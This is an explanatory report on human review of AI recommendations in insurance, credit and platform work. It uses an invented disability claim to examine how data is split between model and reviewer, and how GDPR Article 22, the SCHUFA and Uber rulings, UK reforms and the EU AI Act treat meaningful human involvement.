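# When AI recommends and a person decides: human review, divided access to data and privacy compliance in regulated industries

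## How the arrangement works and who sees what

Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and public agencies increasingly use AI systems to prepare decisions about people. The AI system, here called the model, produces a score, ranking or recommendation about one person's case. A reviewer, such as a loan officer, claims manager, doctor or caseworker, receives that output and makes the final decision.

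The model and the reviewer rarely work from the same material. The model usually runs on a limited set of data fields, while the reviewer can also read letters, phone people and use information that nobody recorded. Organisations defend this arrangement on two grounds. They say it meets the demands of privacy law, because the model handles only part of the file and no machine decides alone. They also say it improves accuracy, because a reviewer with information the model lacks can correct its mistakes.

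Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that 84% of large health insurers in 16 US states were using AI for some operational purpose in a 2024 survey. They attribute the rapid uptake to hopes that AI would speed up laborious tasks, reduce errors and free human reviewers for harder cases. The American Academy of Actuaries' *AI Use Cases in Insurance and Pension* (2026) offers the industry's standard reassurance that human review is "critical for complex, high-stakes decisions". Both defences depend on who has which facts and when, which is easier to follow through a single insurance claim.

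### One claim, from intake to appeal

Ruth Amsel is an invented claimant. She is 54, supervises the night shift in a warehouse, and stopped work in March with a damaged disc in her lower back. Her employer's group disability policy pays part of her salary for as long as she cannot do her own job.

At intake, Amsel fills in a form, her employer confirms her job title and salary, and she signs an authorisation that lets the insurer collect her medical records. Her doctor and the hospital send surgeon's letters, scans, a physiotherapist's handwritten notes, a medication list and a psychiatrist's letter about a depressive episode four years ago. An intake clerk opens all of it to file it. Software may read the documents at this stage too. The Canadian insurer iA Financial Group is exploring an AI agent that would read incoming documents, categorise them and place them in the right part of the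 file, according to *At iA Financial Group, AI is a tool, not a verdict*, an article the trade magazine HRD produced in partnership with the insurer. An insurer using such an agent could keep the psychiatrist's letter from the model that makes the recommendation and still have another AI system read it at intake.

The next step is to select the fields that the model may use, which a data team and the compliance department agreed on long before Amsel fell ill. These fields make up the restricted dataset. In Amsel's case there are seven: age, job code, diagnosis code, the date she stopped work, policy type, salary band and number of earlier claims. Real systems may use more. A slide from a conference of DMEC, a US association for disability and absence management, shows a claim with the person's age (63), sex, diagnosis (osteoarthritis of the right knee), policy type, sedentary lifestyle and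 multiple other conditions. The examiner's estimate of recovery time is 65 days and the AI's is 93. Earlier slides list extracting medical information as one of the software's tasks.

The claims system replaces Amsel's name and policy number with a code, then sends the code and the seven fields to an outside vendor, which runs the model on its own servers. The insurer keeps the key that links the code to her.

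The model recommends refusal, with a confidence of 78%. Most past claimants with her diagnosis code and a supervisor's job code, which the insurer classes as light work, went back to their jobs within twelve weeks.

A case manager then opens the claim. The recommendation and the percentage appear at the top of the screen, and the full file is available through a row of tabs. Showing the percentage can create a privacy risk. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, points out that attackers can use confidence scores to learn about the people in a model's training data. Withholding the scores reduces that risk but also makes it harder for honest users to judge when to rely on the output.

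The case manager phoned Amsel the week before, and she told him that her shift has been short-staffed for a year and that she loads lorries herself, lifting 20-kilogram boxes. No field in the restricted dataset records this. It is side information, a relevant fact that the reviewer has and the model lacks. It also undermines the recommendation, which was based on her job being light work. He approves the claim. This is an override, a final decision that departs from the recommendation.

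The system logs the seven fields, the model version, the recommendation, the decision, the time he spent and the reason he typed. Auditors and compliance staff read the log, and the data team uses it to retrain the model. His note about the lorries, which came from a telephone call, is now in a database that the model's builders can search.

If he had accepted the recommendation instead, Amsel would have received a refusal letter and could have appealed. An appeals officer would then have opened the whole file, the log and any new evidence from Amsel, perhaps a colleague's statement about the lifting. By then, an intake clerk, a case manager, an auditor and the appeals officer could all have read the psychiatrist's letter, but the vendor could not have.

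### Four ways to divide the file

The insurer in the example gave the model less of the file than it gave the case manager, but it could have divided the file differently. In the table, the model "sees" whatever it receives as input.

| Access pattern | The model receives | The case manager receives | Who learns of the depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | Seven coded fields, all medical letters, medication list, notes of the call | The same | Vendor and case manager |
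| The model sees less | Seven coded fields | The whole file and the call | Case manager |
| The model sees more | The whole file and notes of the call | Seven coded fields, the call, the recommendation | Vendor |
| Each sees a different part | Seven coded fields and the medication list | Surgeon's and physiotherapist's letters, the call | Nobody directly, but an antidepressant on the medication list would tell the vendor a good deal |

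In an access split, the model and the reviewer see different parts of the file. Every row except the top one describes such a split. The last column shows privacy exposure, meaning which parties can see or infer which facts about an identifiable person. Exposure has no single total, because a split can reduce it for one party and not for another. For example, moving from "both see everything" to "the model sees less" hides the psychiatrist's letter from the vendor, but the case manager can still see all of it. A claim that a split "protects privacy" therefore needs to name the party it protects against.

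What people can infer from a recommendation matters as much as what they are shown. Inference leakage occurs when a recommendation lets its reader work out something about data the reader was not shown. For example, if the model has access to more data than the case manager, an unexpectedly long predicted absence might suggest to the case manager that the file contains something besides a back problem. A party that receives only part of a file may also be able to reconstruct some of the rest.

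The rows describe permissions, which can differ from what people actually read. iA Financial Group is piloting a tool for the review that falls 24 months into a long-term disability claim, when the test for continued benefits usually changes. The tool takes in the medical documents, builds a timeline of treatments and shows which physician recommended what. HRD reports that it is expected to save about half the case manager's time, because the manager can absorb the file "in minutes rather than hours". The case manager also has access to the whole file and to the conversation with the claimant. But a manager who reads only the timeline sees less of the medical record than the tool processed, and would miss any letter the tool left out.

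The final decision can wrongly refuse benefits to someone who qualifies, which would deprive Amsel of an income, or wrongly approve them for someone who does not, at the expense of the insurer and eventually of other policyholders. A case manager could avoid every wrongful refusal by approving every claim, so a fall in one kind of error is hard to interpret without knowing how the other changed. Both are hard to count, because wrongful refusals are discovered mainly when people appeal, and hardly anyone complains about a wrongful approval.

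### Why the model gets less

Organisations most readily cite privacy law as the reason for this arrangement. The EU's general data protection law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, imposes a duty of data minimisation, which means an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its stated purpose. British law kept the same wording, and the ICO explains what it means for machine learning. The duty applies when developers train a model on past cases and again each time someone runs it on a new one. Developers must decide which features are relevant to the purpose and leave out the rest, and they may not collect data just because it might prove useful.

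However, the ICO does not read the principle as a ban on large datasets. It accepts that more data generally makes a model more accurate, and that fairness requires a model to be accurate enough for its purpose. Leaving out a field that Amsel's claim depends on, such as the physical demands of her job, could satisfy the principle but breach the fairness requirement.

Replacing her name with a code produces pseudonymised data, which no longer contains direct identifiers but can still be linked back to her by someone who holds the means to do so. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, issued guidelines for consultation that treat such data as personal if the organisation "or someone else" can make the link (EDPB, 2025). Pseudonymisation lowers risk and can help an organisation meet its other obligations, but the seven fields are still subject to data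 protection law.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to narrow the definition of personal data. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states' agreed position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position.

American health privacy law has a comparable but narrower principle. HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, requires hospitals, doctors and health plans to limit most uses and disclosures of health information to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), explains that each organisation must identify which classes of staff need access, to which types of information and on what conditions. However, the rule exempts disclosures that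 the patient has authorised, and Amsel signed an authorisation on the day she claimed. The rule also would not bind her insurer. *Are the following types of insurance covered under HIPAA*, an archived answer from the same department, states that disability income policies are not health plans under the law. A US disability insurer that cites "minimum necessary" as its reason for restricting the model is therefore describing a sensible policy of its own, or a duty under another law or contract.

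Anti-discrimination law gives insurers a different reason to hold data back. They may drop sex, ethnicity or postcode from a model to reduce the risk of treating groups unequally, though other fields can act as proxies for the missing ones. They may also avoid data that brings extra duties. Colorado, for instance, requires life insurers to maintain a governance and risk management framework when they add outside data, such as education and court records, to traditional underwriting factors, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

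Contracts also restrict the model. A hospital may release records for assessing one claim but forbid their use in training software, and an employer may negotiate limits when it buys a group policy. Many employers seem not to have negotiated such limits. IBI's *AI in Claims Management*, which draws on a survey of 502 human resources and benefits decision-makers, reports a wide gap between their awareness of AI at their disability insurers and the protective steps they have taken.

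Some information stayed with the reviewer simply because it was inconvenient to give to a model. For years, models could not use a physiotherapist's handwriting or a telephone call. That obstacle is disappearing. In Risk & Insurance's *From Automation to Augmentation*, an executive at the insurer MSIG USA describes tools that take in hundreds of pages that staff used to spend hours reading, and iA's case managers already use software that writes up their calls. Once Amsel's remark about the lorries exists as text, only a deliberate rule keeps it from the model. Each such advance also reduces the advantage the reviewer had from side information.

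### Why a person decides

The main legal reason in Europe is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing Amsel an income would surely have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

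Even where one of those exceptions applies, the organisation may not base a solely automated decision on health data or other especially sensitive data unless it has explicit consent or the decision serves a substantial public interest laid down in law. It must also have suitable safeguards in place. Amsel's insurer gains little by withholding the psychiatrist's letter, because the diagnosis code among the seven fields is also health data. It is simpler to have a case manager make the final decision, since Article 22 does not cover decisions that a person really makes.

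Human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer considers the case and has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. The UK's amended version of Regulation (EU) 2016/679 (the GDPR) treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk and requires developers to design systems for those uses so that people can oversee them. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which broadly means giving the model's output too much weight relative to one's own information.

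Whether this duty covers Amsel's claim depends on who pays her. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classes a system as high-risk if it recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit. It places claims management in private health insurance outside the high-risk insurance category, which covers risk assessment and pricing. By the same reasoning, the duty would probably not apply to a private disability insurer's claims model, but it would apply to a near-identical model at a public sickness benefit office.

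According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, but is required once it does. The classification can, however, depend on what the reviewer reads. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A public body that used a timeline tool like iA's and let staff rely on the timeline alone would have trouble meeting that condition.

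The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and opened them for comment until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone systems of this type from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

American rules are more piecemeal. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health and disability insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed clinician to make the final decision. Amsel wants income rather than care, so the act does not appear to help her.

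### What the design takes for granted

Several things have to go right for Amsel to get her money. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), effective human oversight requires that the right information is available and that the person notices it, interprets it correctly and is able to act. A workable intervention must also exist. For a case manager with a recommendation on the screen, these conditions come down to four assumptions.

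One is that the reviewer has useful side information. The telephone call qualifies because it is relevant, apparently true and missing from the model's data. The psychiatrist's letter is also missing from the data, but that doesn't make it useful, since a case manager who reads it might start to doubt that Amsel's back pain is physical and lean towards a wrongful refusal. Other claims contain only the coded fields and a form that repeats them, so the reviewer has no information that the model lacks.

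The arrangement also assumes that the reviewer has enough time for each claim. In an annual trade survey that Risk & Insurance helped to run, 55% of adjusters who handle workplace injury claims, a related line of insurance, said in 2026 that they had too many claims to manage, up from 40% a year earlier. According to the article on iA, AI could ease the load by taking over clerical work, and a case manager relieved of such work "can carry more files". If the insurer uses the saved time to assign more files, the reviewer has no more time for each claimant than before.

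The arrangement also assumes that the reviewer can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, and this can fail in more than one way. Automation bias would have led the case manager to accept the refusal despite what he heard on the phone. Automation neglect is the opposite fault of giving the model's output too little weight. A case manager prone to it would override sound recommendations along with unsound ones. Signal-dependence neglect is harder to notice. The case manager reads the diagnosis code and the job title, concludes that she can probably work, and feels more certain when he sees that the model reached the same conclusion. But both conclusions rest on the same two fields, so the agreement adds much less than it seems to. Telling reviewers about these tendencies may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers,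 does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Finally, the reviewer has to be free to override the AI in practice as well as formally. Suppose the case manager must write a justification for each override but not for each acceptance, and his supervisor tracks how many claims he closes in a day. He then has the authority to override but a steady reason not to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and about an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. In *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, researchers at Stanford Law School raise a similar concern about health insurers, whose reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to judge AI recommendations well.

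A well-run claims department might sometimes meet all four of these assumptions, but evidence is needed on whether organisations generally do, and on the separate claim about privacy. Does the law accept a decision like the one on Amsel's claim as a human decision, and on what conditions? Does restricting the model's data reduce her privacy exposure, and to whom? And are wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals both rarer than they would be if the model or the case manager decided alone?

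## Laws and rulings on when a decision counts as human

Ruth Amsel's case manager read the recommendation, remembered a telephone call and overrode the model. Few lawyers would call that an automated decision. Claims where he accepts the recommendation are harder to classify, because he may have thought about it for twenty minutes or not at all. European and British law treat those two cases differently, and the insurer may have to prve which one applies.

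### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three elements are all present: a decision about a person, sole reliance on automated processing (which includes profiling), and a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and regulators read the word broadly. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the British regulator (ICO) counts as a decision any conclusion, reached after analysis, that may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. It excludes software that only applies a rule somebody has already set. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made that choice itself, and using its card reader involves no new decision. A lettings platform does make a decision if its software weighs an applicant's rental history, landlords'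 ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. The model in Amsel's case, which weighs seven fields to predict whether she can work, resembles the lettings platform.

Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, finances or performance at work. Article 22 does not restrict profiling in itself. An insurer that meets the GDPR's other requirements may profile Amsel, but Article 22 becomes relevant when the profile determines the outcome of her claim.

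A legal or similarly significant effect is usually easy to establish in the fields this report covers. The ICO gives refusal of a public benefit, visa or licence as examples of legal effects, and automatic refusal of an online credit application as a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation has neither kind of effect. Some actions significantly affect only some people. Freezing a bank account may only inconvenience one customer but leave another unable to pay rent, so the ICO advises organisations to protect everyone affected unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart.

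Most disputes over Article 22 depend on the word "solely". Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result. The regulators rejected a literal reading, which would let an organisation escape the article by having anyone press a button. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, quotes the central passage, under which organisations cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement".

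In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 22, though worded as a right, prohibits in principle solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Amsel therefore doesn't have to object before the article protects her. An organisation that wants to let the model decide alone has to show in advance that one of the article's exceptions applies.

### The test of meaningful involvement

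Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, have actual influence on the result, and consider all the relevant data. In an example that could describe Amsel's claim, a system produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. Under the guidelines, that decision is not solely automated.

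The AEPD explains what each requirement means in practice. It illustrates authority with the example of a prison officer who handles a report containing a predicted risk of reoffending. The officer cannot change the prediction or the judge's parole decision, so the officer's presence adds no human involvement to the decision. The intake clerk who filed Amsel's documents is in the same position.

The competence a reviewer needs depends on the subject. An automated diagnosis needs review by a health professional from the relevant specialty who knows enough about the facts to dispute it. The reviewer also has to understand what the system can and cannot do. A case manager who did not know that the job code for "supervisor" stands for light work would have trouble noticing that Amsel's job is not light work.

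Actual influence is harder to show than authority, because a job description can grant authority while the conditions of the job remove it. The AEPD tells organisations to look for pressure on the reviewer, which can arise when the organisation has spent so much on the system that nobody wants to question it, when it caps the number of disputed decisions, or when disputing a decision could harm the reviewer. Reviewers also need enough time. Someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day has to read and analyse 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a draft that the Dutch regulator put out for consultation in March 2025 similarly required assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted.

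Neither the AEPD nor the ICO sets a minimum share of recommendations that reviewers must override, and it is hard to see how they could, because a good reviewer of a very accurate model would rarely depart from it. A reviewer who has overridden nothing in two years should still worry the compliance department, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is approving recommendations without scrutiny or the model is excellent.

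The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has tried to turn the test into things an organisation can check. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, asks whether:

- each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift;
- the organisation periodically tests how reviewers decide without the system;
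- it deliberately inserts faulty outputs, where this is safe, and records how accurately and quickly reviewers respond;
- more than one person independently checks decisions with legal or other serious effects;
- it records and analyses every override.

The EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions and states that it is not a formal test of compliance. If a private insurer met every item, that would be useful evidence of compliance but would not guarantee it.

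The EDPS warns that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is deficient, and the organisation should not put it into production until it has fixed the problem. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reviewers make these systems accurate. If an insurer presented the many bad refusals its case managers catch as a success, they would, by the EDPS's reasoning, be a reason to withdraw the model.

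### A reviewer who cannot see the model's inputs

The fourth requirement, consideration of all the relevant data, can conflict with an access split. Under the AEPD's version, the reviewer must be able to know everything that shaped the automated output, including the person's data and possibly how the organisation collected them, plus whatever else the case requires that the system did not consider. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should similarly take account of the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based. Yet the EDPS checklist calls for screens that mask sensitive data "not strictly necessary for decision-making review".

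Suppose Amsel's insurer gives the model access to more data than the case manager has, including the psychiatrist's letter. The model recommends refusal, partly because of the letter. The case manager may overrule it, but he cannot tell whether the model misread the letter or whether an old depressive episode has any bearing on a damaged disc. The insurer would struggle to show that he considered all the relevant data. Giving him the letter would fix the review, but it would also tell him about the depression, which the split was meant to prevent.

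The regulators' demands are compatible for data that plainly have nothing to do with the outcome, such as Amsel's bank details when the question is whether she can lift boxes. But they leave little room for withholding from the reviewer data that influenced the recommendation. The reviewer needs the letter if it is relevant to the claim, and if it isn't, data minimisation should have kept it from the model.

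That argument is a little too simple, because a model may draw on hundreds of fields that each contribute almost nothing, and a person can make a sound decision without reading them all. An insurer could show the case manager the few factors that most affected the recommendation, let him open the underlying document when he needs it, and record each time he does. Or it could send claims with psychiatric evidence to a smaller group of reviewers. Both options would limit exposure of the data without leaving the reviewer uninformed. It remains unsettled whether either satisfies the legal test, and a list of influential factors could itself disclose the claimant's depression.

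The opposite arrangement, in which the model sees less than the case manager, causes less trouble because he can inspect the model's seven fields and everything else. But the insurer then has to let him read the relevant medical letters and give him time to do it. It cannot claim that his review is meaningful while also assuring Amsel that hardly anyone opens her records.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

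In SCHUFA, case C-634/21, the Court of Justice dealt with information divided between two companies. SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

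The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ challenged that refusal before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court held on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and readily treated that calculation as profiling. To find that the score significantly affected the person, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score was too low.

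The Court was particularly concerned about what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score, but it would not have owed OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, because it would not have been treated as making one. OQ could have claimed an explanation only from the lender, which had the score but did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The Court therefore rejected this reading of Article 22.

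For organisations that divide work between a model and a reviewer, the ruling means that having a person at the end of the process does not by itself make the decision human. If loan officers at a bank refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the score may count as the decision even though an officer signs each letter. The Court set no threshold for "strongly". "Almost all cases" was a finding about the banks in that dispute, and a lender whose staff depart from the score in, say, one case out of five could not tell from the judgment whether its score counted as the decision.

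The ruling also does not apply directly to every vendor. SCHUFA was a controller, an organisation that decides why and how it uses personal data. Amsel's vendor runs the model on the insurer's instructions, which would normally make it a processor and leave the insurer responsible for the decision. That would change if the vendor sold its own return-to-work score to insurers generally and they all refused claims based on it.

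Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scoring. PPC Land lists several examples, including a September 2025 Austrian ruling that found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful and a German court's order two months later that SCHUFA explain how it calculates individual scores.

### The Amsterdam rulings on token review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to consider reviewers inside the company that ran the model, unlike SCHUFA, which concerned a person outside it. Drivers had brought several cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, which the court decided on 4 April 2023. Some of the drivers had lost access to Uber's platform after its software flagged signs of fraud.

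Uber maintained that people had made those decisions. It said a specialist risk team investigated the flags, and two of its members had to agree before a driver was permanently removed. The Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021 and found no solely automated decision, but the Court of Appeal reversed that finding. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the dismissals was much more than symbolic, and had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge they had.

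Having two employees review a decision does not guarantee that a court will count it as human. If both take the software's flag as proof, the second adds little to the first. Uber had to show what its employees had contributed, and a policy document describing a careful investigation does not establish that anyone carried one out in a particular driver's case.

The log in Amsel's claim would be better evidence because it records how long the case manager spent and the reason he gave. But if the system asked him to type a reason only for overrides, the insurer would have good evidence of human judgement for those, where nobody doubts it, and almost none for claims where he accepted the AI's recommendation.

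### The 2026 fine on Uber

The largest penalty so far for breaching Article 22 also concerns Uber drivers. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of EUR 824,990,000. The case began when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The AP handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

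According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 when they detected suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber had made fully automated decisions that the GDPR prohibits and had not told drivers enough about them. The AP accepts that Uber has since stopped both infringements.

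Uber disputes part of this. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports for Reuters that the company called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to contest suspensions. It described the fraud suspensions as usually brief. It also denied ever automating a permanent deactivation and said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

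The GDPR caps penalties of this kind at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land calculates that the AP's fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, a little under half the maximum. The number of drivers did not determine the amount.

The case does not show compliance officers how much human review they need. The French regulator, the CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations fell under Article 22 because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP therefore did not need to decide whether two minutes with a file would have been enough, or what the reviewer should have been able to see. The fine establishes that making such decisions without human review is unlawful where no exception applies, and the 2023 rulings add that symbolic review counts as none. Neither the fine nor the rulings identify the point at which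 review becomes sufficient.

Uber has appealed its fine over automated driver suspensions, and there was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026. The two sides disagree about whether software alone ever removed a driver permanently, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026). If Uber produces evidence that employees looked at those cases, a court may have to judge the quality of their review.

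### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

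Article 22A contains the definitions, including meaningful human involvement, which the EU has only in guidance and case law. It also requires organisations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling. Article 22B sets the remaining restrictions, mainly for health data and other especially sensitive information. Article 22C requires organisations making a significant automated decision to give the person information about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

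The effect differs greatly between industries. A British lender that scores applicants on income and repayment history can now let the model decide alone in many more situations, provided it has a legal basis and the safeguards in place, so having a person review every case is becoming a business choice. Amsel's insurer would gain much less because its model uses a diagnosis code. Under the ICO's draft, a solely automated decision that relies even partly on health data requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition. The second option is available only when the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law. The insurer would therefore still have a strong reason to keep its case manager.

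Under the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the case manager would need to review the decision while he can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, along with a record of how the human took part.

Spot checks do not make a whole process human. Suppose an insurer's model settles 1,000 claims and a manager examines 100 of them before the letters go out. The other 900 are still solely automated decisions. The EDPS checklist recommends examining a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, to audit the oversight rather than to decide the cases.

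The ICO counts human involvement only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision to the person. If the model alone refuses Amsel's claim, the refusal is solely automated even if an appeals officer later reads the entire file, though the appeal may supply the human intervention that Article 22C requires. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either.

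A decision can count as human even when the person's involvement is modest, as one of the ICO's examples shows. An automatic clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The manager can understand every input at a glance, though, which is seldom possible with a model's prediction about someone's health or creditworthiness.

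None of this is final yet. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Hogan Lovells (2026), a law firm, reported that final guidance was due in the summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A new Information Commission had taken over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still publishes under the initials ICO.

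A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and it will carry more weight because the regulator takes such codes into account when enforcing the law. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), the regulator spent part of the autumn collecting evidence on AI agents for the code. Organisations can reasonably plan around the March draft, although, unlike the statute, it is not binding.

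The draft could affect many systems that organisations do not currently regard as automated. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the draft's likely effects, reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many call their systems "decision support", and infers that many of these systems retain some human involvement. The inference may be right, but organisations choose this label themselves, so it is weak evidence of what their reviewers do. The same document reports that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, while 67% report significant checking. Many of those that check outputs without reporting significant checking presumably give them only a quick look.

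### The AI Act and the changes still to come

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that no person really makes, whereas the design duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems even when a person makes every decision. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. To the extent that the organisation controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

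This last duty matters for restricted datasets. If a public sickness benefit office withheld all measures of physical work from a model that predicts fitness for work, it might protect claimants' privacy a little but leave the model with inadequate inputs. A reviewer who knew that a claimant's job involved lifting could correct the outcome of some claims, but the model's data would still be inadequate.

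An organisation can comply with either the AI Act or the GDPR and still break the other. If overworked staff accept everything a system recommends, their decisions could be solely automated under the GDPR, even if the system has the clear explanations, warning about automation bias and prominent override button that the AI Act envisages. Conversely, a thorough reviewer does not relieve the developer of its design duties under the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, but Article 14 of the AI Act will not bind stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until 2 December 2027.

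Regulators are likely to turn to recruitment first. The European Data Protection Board plans an action on recruitment for 2027. In each of its earlier annual actions, national regulators examined a shared issue in their own countries and pooled the results. They should find many solely automated decisions if the rest of Europe resembles Britain, where the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on them, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

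Article 22 may change before then. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, would turn it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. PPC Land reports that the proposal would also specify that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human alternative is available. This matters most for the contract exception. At present, if an insurer claims that full automation is necessary for its contracts, someone can object that a case manager could do the job, but the proposal would remove that objection.

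PPC Land suggests that the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text. It might have, but Uber would still have had to show that the deactivations met one of the conditions, and the finding that it informed drivers poorly is based on a separate article. The present Article 22 stays in force until the member states and the European Parliament adopt a common text.

### What a human decision does not change

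If the case manager really decides Amsel's claim, the insurer falls outside Article 22 only. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the introduction to its draft guidance, reminds organisations that they must still comply with every other provision that applies to their use of personal data. The EDPS makes the same point about EU institutions, whose data protection duties cover any system that processes personal data, whether or not it makes automated decisions. The insurer still has at least five duties under the GDPR.

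| Duty | What the insurer still has to do |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Identify a lawful ground for using Amsel's data, and a further condition for her health data |
| Data minimisation | Justify each field the model receives and each document the case manager can open |
| Security | Protect the file, the vendor's copy of the seven fields, the key that links them to her, and the log |
| Transparency | Tell her what data it uses, for what purposes and who receives them |
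| Impact assessment | Assess the risks before it starts, if the processing is likely to put people at high risk |

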